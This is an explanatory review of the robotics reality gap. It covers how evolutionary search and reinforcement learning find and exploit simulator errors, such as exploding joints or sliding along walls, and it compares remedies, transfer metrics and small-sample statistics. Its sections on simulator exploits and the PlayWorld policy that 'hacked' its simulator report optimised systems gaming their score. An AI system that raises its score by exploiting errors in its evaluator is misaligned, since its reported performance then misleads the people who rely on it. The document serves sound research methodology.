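# Which reality-gap methods stopped robot controllers from exploiting simulator errors: the comparative evidence

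## Simulator exploits and five remedies

A robot controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. In research on learning robots, it is often a small neural network. An optimisation algorithm sets the network's numbers by trying many candidate controllers, scoring each one, and building new candidates from those that scored well. The score is the controller's fitness, for example the distance that a legged robot walks before it falls.

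Most of this testing happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body would move and what its sensors would read. Simulated tests run faster than real time and don't wear out the motors. The researchers then load the best controller onto the physical robot, a step called transfer, and very often the robot performs badly. *Evolutionary robotics*, a 2015 review of research that breeds robot controllers by artificial evolution, treats it as well established that most solutions evolved in simulation do not work on the real robot.

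The reality gap is the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the physical robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of current methods, instead uses the term for the difference between the two environments, and calls the difference in one controller's scores the performance gap. It adds that making the environments identical is neither possible nor necessary. A simulator can be wrong about a great deal without harm, as long as the controller does not depend on the parts that are wrong.

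### How an optimiser finds simulator errors

An evolutionary algorithm works much like animal breeding. It starts with a population of controllers whose numbers are set at random. Most of these controllers do nothing useful. The computer runs each one on the simulated robot for a set time and scores its behaviour. This score is called its fitness. The algorithm then selects high-scoring controllers as parents and makes the next generation by copying them with small random changes (mutation) and by mixing the numbers of two parents (crossover). It repeats these steps until it has used its allotted tests or a controller reaches a target score. A run is one complete pass from a random start to a final controller. Because every step involves chance, two runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different controllers.

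Only the score counts in this loop, not physical plausibility or the researcher's intentions. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) describes a common consequence. A simulated legged robot is a set of separate bodies, which the physics software has to keep attached at the joints at every time step. That calculation can become unstable. Some controllers move the limbs in a way that breaks the joints, so the simulated robot "explodes" and its main body shoots off at high speed. If fitness is distance travelled, such a controller scores very well. The same motor commands take a physical robot nowhere, because the instability exists only in the simulator. This is a simulator exploit, a behaviour whose high simulated score depends on an error in the simulator.

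An engineer can test a simulator and still miss a fault that a search later exploits, partly because the search runs far more trials. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis assume millions of fitness evaluations. Suppose one random controller in 100,000 triggers a given fault. An engineer who watches 100 random controllers has about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing it, while a search that scores a million will trigger it about ten times. Engineers also tend to try sensible motions, which are rare in the first generation of an evolutionary search. Selection then makes exploiting the fault common, because a controller that gains a little from it leaves more copies, and some of those gain more. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describes minor flaws in simulated physics growing into whole strategies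 in this way, often from bugs the researchers had not known about.

A line of algebra makes the problem plainer. For any controller *c*,

simulated fitness(*c*) = real fitness(*c*) + error(*c*).

The search algorithm maximises a controller's simulated score, which is the sum of its real performance and the simulator's error. Raising either term raises the score, so where the error is easier to raise, the search will raise the error. The average error over all controllers may be close to zero, but the search returns the controller with the highest score, which is more likely than most to have a large error in its favour. A simulator can therefore pass every check on ordinary motions and still lead the search to a controller whose score overstates its real performance.

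The argument also applies to reinforcement learning, which has replaced evolutionary search in much of robotics and adjusts a controller (in that field, a "policy") to collect more reward. Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that a policy can score very well in simulation just by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases.

### Three causes of failure on the robot

A controller can fail on the robot without having exploited a simulator error. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) starts from the premise that every simulator leaves some things out and models the rest inaccurately. These two shortcomings lead to different kinds of failure.

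When a simulator leaves something out, its programmer usually has to put something arbitrary in its place for the program to run. A controller can come to depend on this arbitrary substitute, which is called exploitation. Jakobi expects such controllers to fail on the robot more often than not, because they depend on things that may not exist in the real world.

Ordinary imprecision is a different problem, in which the simulator models the right things with slightly wrong values, such as too much friction, a motor that responds too promptly, or a battery whose voltage never sags under load. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of a "near certainty" that programs which work well on simulated robots would fail on real ones because of differences in sensing and actuation. *Noise and the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) quotes this warning before presenting its own experiments.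 How much imprecision matters depends on the controller. A controller that keeps correcting itself from its sensor readings can tolerate a good deal, usually more than one that plays back a fixed sequence of commands, although Jakobi points out that even a fixed sequence can work if the task is easy enough.

The third cause is that some controllers were already poor in simulation, regardless of the simulator's accuracy. The search may have stopped too early, the task may have been too hard for it, or the best-scoring controller may have had lucky starting positions in the few simulated trials that determined its fitness. This matters for judging remedies because several make the search harder. Jakobi warns that if a simulator varies too much at random, good controllers fail to evolve. A remedy could then remove every exploit and still produce a robot that fails at its task.

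Exploitation and imprecision are hard to separate in practice. If a simulator slightly overstates friction, a search that benefits from the error over many generations will end with a gait that needs the extra grip. To classify a given failure, researchers have to measure the same controller both in simulation and on the robot. A better score on the robot does not show which cause a remedy addressed, because the remedy may only have made controllers more tolerant of imprecision.

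### The five remedies

The remedies differ most in when the physical robot enters. Noise and minimal simulation keep it out of the search altogether. Transferability penalties and simulator co-evolution bring it in at intervals during the search, and evaluation on the robot uses it throughout. (All five need the robot at the end, to check the result.)

Adding noise means disturbing the simulated sensors and motors at random. Jakobi and colleagues hoped that noise would blur the simulator's deficiencies, because a controller that works only when a sensor returns exactly the simulated value will score badly once the value varies. The method assumes that the simulator's errors are small enough for the noise to cover, and that the noise is about as strong as on the real robot. If the noise level is unrealistic, controllers can evolve that depend on it. The search itself uses no robot trials (a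 robot trial is one test of one controller on the physical robot), although Jakobi and colleagues first measured how noisy their robot's sensors and motors were. The current form of the remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical or visual parameters, such as masses, delays, textures and lighting, during training. It assumes that a controller able to cope with the whole range will also cope with the real robot. *Evolutionary robotics* notes that requiring robustness can rule out controllers that would have done better on the robot but tolerate slightly less noise.

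To build one of Jakobi's minimal simulations, the designer first lists the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that suffice for the task. The simulator models these roughly and varies them slightly between trials. It varies everything else so much that no controller can score well consistently by depending on it. The variation has to come between trials because a controller can learn to depend on noise that is present in every trial. Jakobi admits that the arbitrary parts of a simulation are difficult to spot. For example, if the designer knows only that a sensor returns something between 0 and 13, the program must still produce a particular number, and the way it picks that number is arbitrary too. The method therefore assumes that the designer finds every arbitrary part, that the listed interactions are sufficient, and that the search is strong enough to succeed amid so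 much variation. The search needs no trials on the real robot, but the designer must know the robot well enough to judge how inaccurate the model is.

A transferability penalty changes the search objectives and leaves the simulator as it is. Now and then, about a dozen to twenty times in all, the algorithm runs one of its controllers on the robot and measures the disparity, the distance between the simulated and the real behaviour. It uses these tests to learn to predict the disparity of all the other controllers from features of their simulated behaviour. The search then has two objectives, high fitness and low predicted disparity. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, whose group developed the method, think that this is easier than repairing the simulator, because twenty robot trials are not enough to add aerodynamics to a simulator that has none, whereas exploding robots and impossible jumps are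 easy to recognise and avoid. The main assumption is that the simulator models at least some good behaviour accurately. If it models the robot's best gait badly, the penalty will steer the search away from that gait.

Simulator co-evolution tries to correct the simulator's errors. *Evolutionary Robotics for Legged Machines* (Lipson, Bongard and colleagues, 2006) describes the cycle. Researchers evolve a controller in a rough simulator and run the best one once on the robot. If the robot behaves as predicted, they stop. Otherwise, they run a second evolutionary search, this time over simulators, and score each simulator by how closely it reproduces the sensor data recorded from the robot. They then use the best simulator to evolve a new controller and repeat the cycle. Each cycle needs one robot trial, so a handful of trials may be enough, but the method requires much more computing.

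This approach assumes that some setting of the simulator's adjustable parts comes close to the real robot. No choice of masses and delays will correct a simulator that models a bending leg as rigid, and for such cases Aljalbout and colleagues describe adding learned corrections to the simulator. The approach also assumes that the measurements cover whatever the next search will try. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports on simulators that learned from 10,000 rows of recorded walking, none of which contained a fall. Policies trained in those simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside them, but in all 80 episodes outside them.

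Evaluating controllers on the real robot eliminates simulator exploits because there is no simulator, but it is slow and wears out the hardware. Jakobi cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot took 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving, with 100 generations at 39 minutes each. *Evolutionary robotics* puts the realistic limit at a few hundred evaluations, compared with the millions that a simulator allows. A person or device must also return the robot to its starting position and keep it powered. The method assumes that the hardware survives and that the test room resembles the place of use, since a controller can come to depend on a laboratory's lighting much as it can on a simulator bug. Many groups now compromise by training in simulation first and finishing on the robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues,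 2026) studied this arrangement in more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot.

### What one working robot proves

Proof-of-concept studies, in which a group proposes a method, applies it and shows a robot doing the task, are common in this field. Such a demonstration proves that one controller transferred, but not that the remedy was the reason. The robot may have been easy to simulate, as Jakobi and colleagues say of their own, a two-wheeled machine less than six centimetres across. The task may have tolerated a lot of imprecision, or the run may have been lucky. According to the review *Evolutionary robotics*, a result obtained once supports no conclusion beyond "it is possible to obtain this result", and control experiments are mandatory.

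*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) trained a robotic fish's controller in a crude simulator that needs little computation. The researchers let the controller set only a few swimming parameters because they expected an unrestricted one to exploit whatever the simulator could not penalise. That is plausible, but they did not run the control experiment of testing an unrestricted controller on the fish. They acknowledge that their experiments do not prove the general claim.

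The missing control is an unprotected baseline, in which the same optimisation runs in the same simulator without the remedy and the final controllers are tested on the same robot. If those controllers fail and the protected ones work, over enough runs to make luck an unlikely explanation, the difference can be attributed to the remedy. If the baseline works just as well, there may have been no exploit to stop. Even a clear advantage for the remedy would not show whether it stopped exploitation or only made the controllers less sensitive to ordinary imprecision.

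## Telling an exploit from an ordinary loss of performance

Researchers measure the loss of performance on the robot in several ways, and most of them cannot separate an exploit from ordinary imprecision. An invented example makes it easier to see what each measure misses. Suppose a researcher takes four controllers from the same simulator, tests each on the robot and gets these scores:

| Controller | Simulated score | Real score | Points lost |
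|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| C | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| D | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Total | 335 | 254 | 81 |

### Real scores and the performance drop

The simplest measure is the score on the real robot alone. It shows whether the robot is useful, which may be enough for a buyer, but it doesn't show why A failed. If A had also scored 30 in simulation, its 30 on the robot would show only that the search had found a poor controller.

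Many studies report real-world performance as a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a success rate does not show where or why a transfer failed, and that two controllers with the same rate can differ a good deal in robustness. Comparing simulated and real success rates can also miss differences in behaviour. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose robot controllers, one controller put a spoon into a bowl in 80% of simulated trials and 100% of real ones, but it did so "in different ways". The rates were roughly similar even though the simulator did not reproduce the real behaviour.

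The performance drop is a controller's simulated score minus its real score. It estimates the controller's error term, subject to chance variation between trials. The drop reflects every error in the simulator, including those that the search never exploited. Under the rule in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), the method with the smaller drop is better, provided that the difference is large relative to the variation between runs.

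That rule favours controllers that do little. A robot that stands still behaves the same in any simulator, so its drop is zero. In the invented example, the rule would favour D, which lost two points, over B, which lost five, although B is much better. A controller that stands still can also score well on reward itself. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* at first ranked nine learned simulators by the reward their controllers earned in a second simulator. The simulators that came third and fourth had produced controllers that never fell because they never moved. The researcher then added a score for following speed commands, on which standing still scores 0.069 and a good walking controller scores 0.942.

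A large drop in performance can occur without an exploit. If the real motors are a fifth weaker than the simulated ones, every gait may slow down by about a fifth, including gaits that an engineer wrote by hand, so the loss would not depend on what the search selected.

Averages can also make one controller's large loss look like a loss shared by all. The four invented scores fall by 24% in total, but A accounts for 70 of the 81 lost points, and the other three controllers lose only 3% to 5% each. Readers can often detect this from the spread of the real scores. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) evolved gaits for a four-legged robot in ten runs. The best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the robot. The standard deviation rose from 55 mm in simulation to 425 mm on the robot, more than the average distance. A uniform loss would have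 reduced all ten scores similarly, so some gaits must have transferred far better than others.

### Comparing the movements themselves

Two controllers can cover the same distance by quite different movements. Disparity measures catch this by comparing the path of the robot in simulation with its path in reality. For their four-legged robot, Mouret and colleagues took the position of the robot's centre at each moment, squared the distance between the simulated and the real position, and added up the squares. A longer paper on the method by the same three researchers, also from 2013, normalises the squared difference. In general form the disparity of a controller *c* is

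*D*(*c*) = (1/*N*) × Σ ‖*p*_sim(*t*) − *p*_real(*t*)‖²

Here *p*_sim(*t*) and *p*_real(*t*) are the positions at time *t*, the sum runs over the time steps of the trial, and *N* is the normalising term. Squaring gives large departures most of the weight. Without *N*, the number would grow with the length of the trial and the size of the movement, so the results of a ten-second trial and a thirty-second one would not be comparable. *N* could be the number of time steps multiplied by the square of the distance walked. Mouret and colleagues mention joint angles and foot contacts with the ground as alternatives to position, and think that the best choice depends on the task and the simulator. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) extends the comparison from a single pair of paths to sets of simulated and real paths, which allows for repeated trials.

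The four-legged robot's gait had only two adjustable numbers, so Mouret and colleagues could map nearly everything it was able to do, using 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map has four main peaks of high fitness, while the real map seems to have one. They then mapped the mismatch twice, by difference in distance covered and by difference in path. Both maps showed that a whole region of gaits that score well in simulation did not transfer, while much of another high-scoring region did. The difference in distance was therefore enough to find the worst region here. A peak that exists only in simulation is better evidence of an exploit than any single drop in performance, because a search will move toward it. However, the researchers attribute much of the gap to slipping feet and to unstable gaits, in which small inaccuracies grow quickly, so the gap is partly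 ordinary imprecision.

Disparity can also mislead. A robot that sets off 10 degrees to one side ends up about 17 cm from its predicted position after a metre, although it has walked just as far and just as well. An unstable gait can follow different paths in two trials on the same robot, so a researcher needs to know the disparity between repeated real trials before interpreting the disparity with the simulator. A controller that makes the robot stand still again gets a perfect result. Because the differences are squared, *D* is the same whether the simulator overestimated or underestimated the controller's performance, but an exploit always involves overestimation.

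Replay error looks similar, but it checks the simulator only along movements that have already been recorded. Aljalbout and colleagues describe it as feeding the simulator the commands a controller gave on the real robot, without letting the controller react, and averaging the squared difference between the simulated and real states. Accuracy on recorded movements does not guarantee that controllers trained in the simulator will work elsewhere. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* ranked 19 related simulators of a four-legged robot by their prediction error on recorded walking, looking one or eight steps ahead (up to 0.16 seconds). The three best simulators by either measure all produced controllers that failed in the second simulator.

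Human observers can also rate how closely the robot's behaviour resembles the simulated behaviour, as in Jakobi and colleagues' 1995 study. A person sees at once that a robot is dragging itself along instead of walking, whereas a distance score can miss this and a disparity is only a number. But the ratings are coarse, and an observer who knows which controllers had the remedy may rate them too generously. A poor rating also doesn't identify the cause of the mismatch.

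### Comparing a whole set of controllers

All the measures so far deal with one controller at a time. A correlation shows whether, across a set of controllers, those with high simulated scores also have high real ones. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) proposed judging simulators this way in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They used Pearson's correlation, which is +1 when a plot of real scores against simulated scores is exactly a rising straight line, and close to 0 when the two have no linear relation. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the scores.

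In the invented example, the simulator ranks the controllers A, B, C, D and the robot ranks them B, C, D, A. A moves by three places and the others by one each, so the squared differences in rank add up to 12, and the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 12)/(4 × 15) = −0.2. Choosing the best controller in the simulator would mean choosing the worst one on the robot. Without A, the rank correlation is +1. This pattern is what one would expect if A relied on an exploit and the others didn't, but it isn't visible in the average drop of 24%.

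*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced a set of simulated test scenes called SIMPLER, argues that Pearson's correlation is lower when a simulator ranks controllers correctly but gets the spacing between their scores wrong, and that it is too sensitive to noise when the controllers are about equally good. The paper proposes the mean maximum rank violation instead. For each controller, this measure takes the largest real difference in score between that controller and any other that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all the controllers. Swapping two nearly equal controllers therefore raises the measure only slightly. With scores expressed as fractions of 100, the invented example has a value of 0.485, where 0 would mean that the simulator never misordered a pair.

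A high correlation does not rule out exploits. If all four controllers had relied on the same error and lost 60 points each, the real scores would be 40, 35, 20 and 0. Both correlations would be +1, even though none of the controllers would work well. Low correlations are ambiguous too, since they also occur when the controllers barely differ in simulation and their order is due to chance.

### Correcting the error and scoring again

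A more direct test is to correct only the suspected error in a copy of the simulator, then score the same controllers again without retraining them. The change in each controller's score is the contribution of that error. If A falls from 100 to about 30 in the corrected simulator while B, C and D hardly change, the error accounts for A's failure.

A collapse alone does not prove an exploit, because a controller finely tuned to one value of friction may fail at any other value, even if it gained nothing from the error. Testing with a larger error as well as a smaller one helps distinguish the two cases. A controller that exploits excess friction should hold its score or improve as friction rises, whereas a finely tuned one should get worse whether friction rises or falls. The test works only for errors that somebody has thought of and knows how to correct.

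Kadian and colleagues provide an early example. They used reinforcement learning to train nine controllers to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point, using its camera and its measured position. Training took place in Habitat, a simulator that uses 3D scans of real buildings, and the controllers differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used during training. The real tests took place in a laboratory of 6.5 by 10 metres with cardboard obstacles. The researchers scanned the laboratory in three arrangements of obstacles and loaded the scans into Habitat, so that every robot trial had a simulated counterpart with the same start and goal. Each controller drove five routes three times in each arrangement, for a total of 405 trials on the robot, about 40 hours of driving, and another 405 in simulation.

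They first scored the controllers with essentially the settings of a 2019 public competition held in the simulator. All but one of the controllers succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. This must be partly because the simulated scores were nearly all close to the maximum, which left little difference between controllers to base predictions on. With only nine controllers, a correlation of 0.18 is also compatible with true values from roughly −0.55 to 0.75. A second score, which also rewards short routes, correlated better, at 0.603, but the simulator still put 9 of the 36 pairs of controllers in the wrong order.

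The fault was in how Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall, whereas the real robot has bump sensors and stops. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, even if that line passed through an obstacle. Controllers could therefore cut through corners and record routes shorter than any possible in reality.

Kadian and colleagues then rescored the same nine controllers under 22 simulator settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of motor noise, without repeating any robot trials. The best predictions came with sliding off and no motor noise. The competition settings also had no motor noise, so they differed from the best settings only in allowing sliding. Turning sliding off raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for route length from 0.603 to 0.875, and reduced the number of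 misordered pairs from nine to five. Kadian and colleagues concluded that the poor predictions were largely due to controllers exploiting the collisions, and that the winners of the competition might not have won on a real robot.

Their published scores allow a closer look, because only three of the nine controllers had trained with sliding switched on. The other six never had the chance to learn the trick. The averages below are for the route-length score, on which 1 is perfect:

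| Trained with | Controllers | Simulated laboratory, sliding on | Simulated laboratory, sliding off | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding, no motor noise | 3 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| No sliding, motor noise | 6 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Correcting the sliding error brings both groups' simulated scores close to their real ones, which is strong evidence that sliding had inflated the simulated scores. The inflation was about twice as large for the controllers trained with sliding (0.16 against 0.08), as expected if they had learned to use it. But the other six controllers gained too, because sliding helps any controller that bumps into things, so a fall in score after the correction does not prove that a controller had learned to exploit the error. The two groups also differed in motor noise, which makes the comparison between them imperfect.

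The last column fits the usual account of this study less well. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", yet the three policies trained with sliding did slightly better on the robot than the six trained without it. The study shows convincingly that an error can spoil a simulator's predictions, but not that removing the error from training improves performance on the robot. The correlations of 0.844 and 0.875 are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best setting and calculated its correlation on the same nine controllers.

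### Do simulated scores now predict real ones?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report high correlations between simulated and real performance for robot arms that handle everyday objects. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 real picking tasks and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. It had fewer real trials of opening and closing things, and those results were less certain. In *X2Real*, the correlation between success rates was 0.96 for general manipulation tasks but 0.74 over all tasks. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt real scenes in simulation and found the same ranking of controllers as on the real robot. Success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation, which is a performance gap in the harmless direction. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body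 Interactions* (2025) found that simulated and real success generally rose and fell together during training. For one controller packing toys, both peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped markedly by 7,000.

Tests that compared several simulators with the same robot gave less encouraging results. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ran five controllers that take camera images and written instructions on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real arm. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.400 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.700 for REALM. Within VLA-Arena, it ranged from 1.000 when the researchers reworded the instructions to 0.000 when they changed the lighting and the look of the scene. A simulator can therefore predict how controllers will rank on the robot under one kind of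 change but not under another. These correlations are imprecise, though, because five controllers make only ten pairs and each real score rests on five trials per task and condition. *RoboWorld* (2026), which compared a learned simulator with a leaderboard of real-robot results, found that the correlation improved as the number of trials grew.

A more basic limitation of these results as evidence about exploits is that the controllers mostly learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. They were not trained to raise their score in the simulator under test, so they had no opportunity to learn to exploit its errors. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a simulated score in ways that carry over to the robot.

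The few studies that did optimise inside the simulator partly support this. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trained controllers by reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, which was designed for evaluation rather than training. The controllers transferred poorly, even though they had trained on simulated copies of the tasks used in the real test. However, the simulated robot seldom completed the tasks at first, so the researchers had to reward partial progress instead, and that reward may also have contributed to the poor transfer. In *PlayWorld* (2026), a controller trained in a weaker learned simulator tried to "hack" it where the simulator failed to recognise failures, and the controller's success rate on the real robot fell. Training in the researchers' own, better simulator raised real success rates by up to 65%.

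*PrimeSim* (2026) measured how well its learned simulator agreed with a reference environment before and after a controller was optimised in it. The simulator ranked eight fixed controllers correctly and misjudged their success rates by 2.8 percentage points on average. The researchers then trained one controller in the simulator for 200 steps. Its success rate rose from 60.1% to 71.9% in the simulator and from 61.7% to 73.2% in the reference environment, so optimisation did not widen the gap between them. However, the reference environment was itself a simulator standing in for the robot, and 200 steps is a short search. The design is still the right one, and repeating it with a physical robot and a much longer search would provide good evidence of whether a simulator resists exploitation.

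### Controls for a fair test

Researchers who claim to have stopped exploits should score their unprotected baseline both in simulation and on the robot. If they suspect a particular simulator error, they can also score the baseline and the protected controllers in a simulator with that error corrected.

It also needs a behaviour that nobody optimised in the simulator, such as a hand-written gait or, in a comparison of methods on a robot swarm, a random walk. Optimisation cannot have fitted such a behaviour to the simulator's errors, so its drop in performance shows roughly how much loss ordinary imprecision causes. If a hand-written controller went from 50 points to 48 in the invented example, imprecision would explain a loss of about 4%, and A's loss of 70% would need some other cause. The behaviour should be about as fast and vigorous as the optimised ones, because slow movements are easier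 to simulate. Kadian and colleagues wrote a wall-following program by hand, but reported only its simulated scores.

Finally, every method should get the same number of robot trials. If a transferability penalty uses a dozen during the search, as it may, a fair baseline would also use a dozen, for example by testing the final controllers of twelve separate runs and keeping the best. This selection can greatly improve the baseline's result. The four-legged robot's real distances varied so much that the best of ten unprotected gaits was bound to be well above the average of 411 mm. The final scoring then needs fresh trials, the same number for each method, because a controller selected as the best has usually benefited from some luck.

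The starting positions should match too. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that one real trial and one simulated trial from the same starting point may agree poorly. It therefore averages 20 simulated trials from starting points within a 2 cm square around the real one, which takes no extra time on the robot.

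## Small samples and unreported failures

A comparison with a baseline and matched starting positions can still mislead if it rests on too few optimisation runs. Each remedy changes the optimisation, and each run produces one final controller. Ten robot trials of that controller show how reliable it is, but they reveal little about the method because the next run may produce a quite different controller.

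### Runs and trials

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured how large both kinds of variation can be. A low-cost robot arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Its controllers learned by imitating human demonstrations, so they had no simulator to exploit, but the statistical problem is the same. Cowling trained two controllers with the same method on the same 100 demonstrations. One succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, while the other failed all ten and failed all ten again when the test was repeated. Treating the trials, rather than the training runs, as the sample would make the difference between these two runs significant at p < 0.001, even though the method was the same.

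A single controller's score also varies from one test to the next. In 12 cases, Cowling tested the same controller twice on the same ten ball positions. The two scores differed by 2 successes on average, and the outcome changed at 40 of the 120 positions. If every trial had been an independent toss of a weighted coin, about 44 outcomes would have changed.

Measurements made without the robot may not reveal such differences. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) describes four runs of another method on identical data. The resulting controllers got the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, although their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1%.

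The two kinds of variation combine in a simple formula. Suppose a method's controllers have an average success rate *m*, with variance σ² between runs. If a researcher takes *k* controllers from separate runs and tests each one *n* times, the variance of the estimated average is

(1/*k*) × [σ² + (*m*(1 − *m*) − σ²)/*n*]

More trials per controller shrink only the second term in the brackets, whereas more runs shrink everything. For an invented method with an average success rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between runs, the typical error of the estimate is as follows:

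| Design | Robot trials | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 10 trials | 10 | 33 |
| 1 run, 100 trials | 100 | 30 |
| 10 runs, 1 trial each | 10 | 16 |
| 10 runs, 10 trials each | 100 | 10 |

Testing ten separately trained controllers once each gives more information about a training method than testing one controller a hundred times. *PAVE* (2026), which compares ways of training robot controllers, tested three independently trained controllers 100 times each and reported its sample size as three, the number of controllers.

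Trials may also depend on each other. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists shared set-ups, operators and continuous operation as causes. Treating jobs as independent understates the uncertainty when each job starts from the state the previous one left, as in the industrial benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026). *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding controller that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganised, it failed all eight trials from the same starting conditions. If the researchers had tested a second controller only after the reorganisation, they might have blamed its failures on the controller rather than the change in the laboratory.

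### What ten runs can show

*Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca and Birattari, 2016) reports that studies evolving controllers for robot swarms most often use ten runs. If three of the ten final controllers work on real robots, the method's true success rate could plausibly be anything from 7% to 65%. If all ten work, it could be anything from 69% to 100%.

These are exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% intervals. For ten successes in ten trials, the lower limit is 69.15%, because ten in a row would have a 2.5% chance at that success rate. For three successes, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. The Wilson interval is an approximation and somewhat narrower. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists it for every result out of ten, including 11% to 60% for three successes and 72% to 100% for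 ten. Precision improves slowly with more trials. Near a 50% success rate, *RoboLab* (2026) puts the margin at about 30 points either way for ten trials and 10 points for a hundred.

A researcher comparing two methods needs to test the difference between them, for example with Fisher's exact test. Suppose three of ten unprotected controllers work on the robot and all ten protected ones do, so seven of the 20 fail. If the protection made no difference, those seven failures could be distributed among the 20 controllers in 77,520 equally likely ways. Only 120 of those put all seven in the unprotected group, and another 120 put them all in the protected group, which would be just as extreme. The p-value is therefore 240/77,520, or about 0.003, which is strong evidence that the protection helps.

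An experiment of this size could easily miss a smaller effect. With the baseline still at three successes out of ten, nine successes for the remedy give p = 0.02, but eight give 0.07 and seven give 0.18. If a remedy raised the true success rate from 30% to 70%, an experiment with ten runs per side would reach p < 0.05 only about one time in four. The experiments that did would show a gain of at least 50 percentage points, although the true gain is 40. If journals are more likely to publish significant results, the effects they publish from small experiments will be too large.

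Checking by eye whether the intervals overlap doesn't work either. The exact intervals for three and nine successes overlap (7% to 65% and 55% to 100%), even though Fisher's test gives p = 0.02. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, warns against concluding from an overlap that there is no significant difference.

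Distances walked and other graded scores call for rank-based tests. The rank-sum (Mann–Whitney) test ranks the scores of both groups together. With five runs a side, there are 252 ways to divide the ten ranks between the groups. The two most extreme have a combined probability of 2/252, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below about 0.008, however large the remedy's advantage. For p to stay below 0.05, baseline runs may outscore remedy runs in at most two of the 25 possible pairings. With three runs a side, the minimum p-value is 0.1. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* gives the general rule that the test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level with seven or fewer observations in total.

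The signed-rank test, which compares paired values, needs at least six pairs to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If a remedy beats the baseline in all five of five pairs, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which the statistics software company GraphPad explains as the probability of five coins all landing the same way up. With six pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.031.

Comparing several remedies makes small samples a bigger problem, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Five remedies and a baseline make 15 pairs. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by 15 to give 0.0033. A rank-sum test cannot produce a p-value that low with five runs per method. With ten trials per method, Fisher's exact test only just does so when one method succeeds three times and the other succeeds every time.

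### Selection that researchers disclose

This arithmetic assumes that the reported controllers are a fair sample of those the method produced, but often they aren't, as many papers acknowledge.

When a researcher picks the controller that did best in robot trials, its score in those trials tends to overstate its true success rate. Suppose a researcher tests ten controllers ten times each, and each has a true success rate of 50%. The best score will average about 7.4 out of 10 through luck alone, but the controller that earned it will average about 5 in ten new trials. Cowling reports a similar drop for a training recipe chosen because a pilot controller had succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. Another controller, trained separately with the same recipe on the same data, scored 6 and then 8. Cowling left the pilot out of the main comparison and warned that the choice of recipe had depended on the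 robot tests.

Other researchers select controllers by simulated score before testing them on robots. Francesca and Birattari describe studies from 2007 and 2009 in which researchers ran the optimisation 20 times and tested only the best controller on robots. This reduces 20 runs to a sample of one, though it doesn't obviously make transfer look easier, since the top simulated score may be due largely to a simulator error. The same review describes a 2014 study on pushing objects into a cluster, in which researchers tested the best controller from each of ten runs with only a little more work.

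Another solution is to choose at random which robots to retest. *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (2020) evolved walking robots on hardware, then picked 12 at random from those with the best trade-offs between speed and stability and tested each 80 more times.

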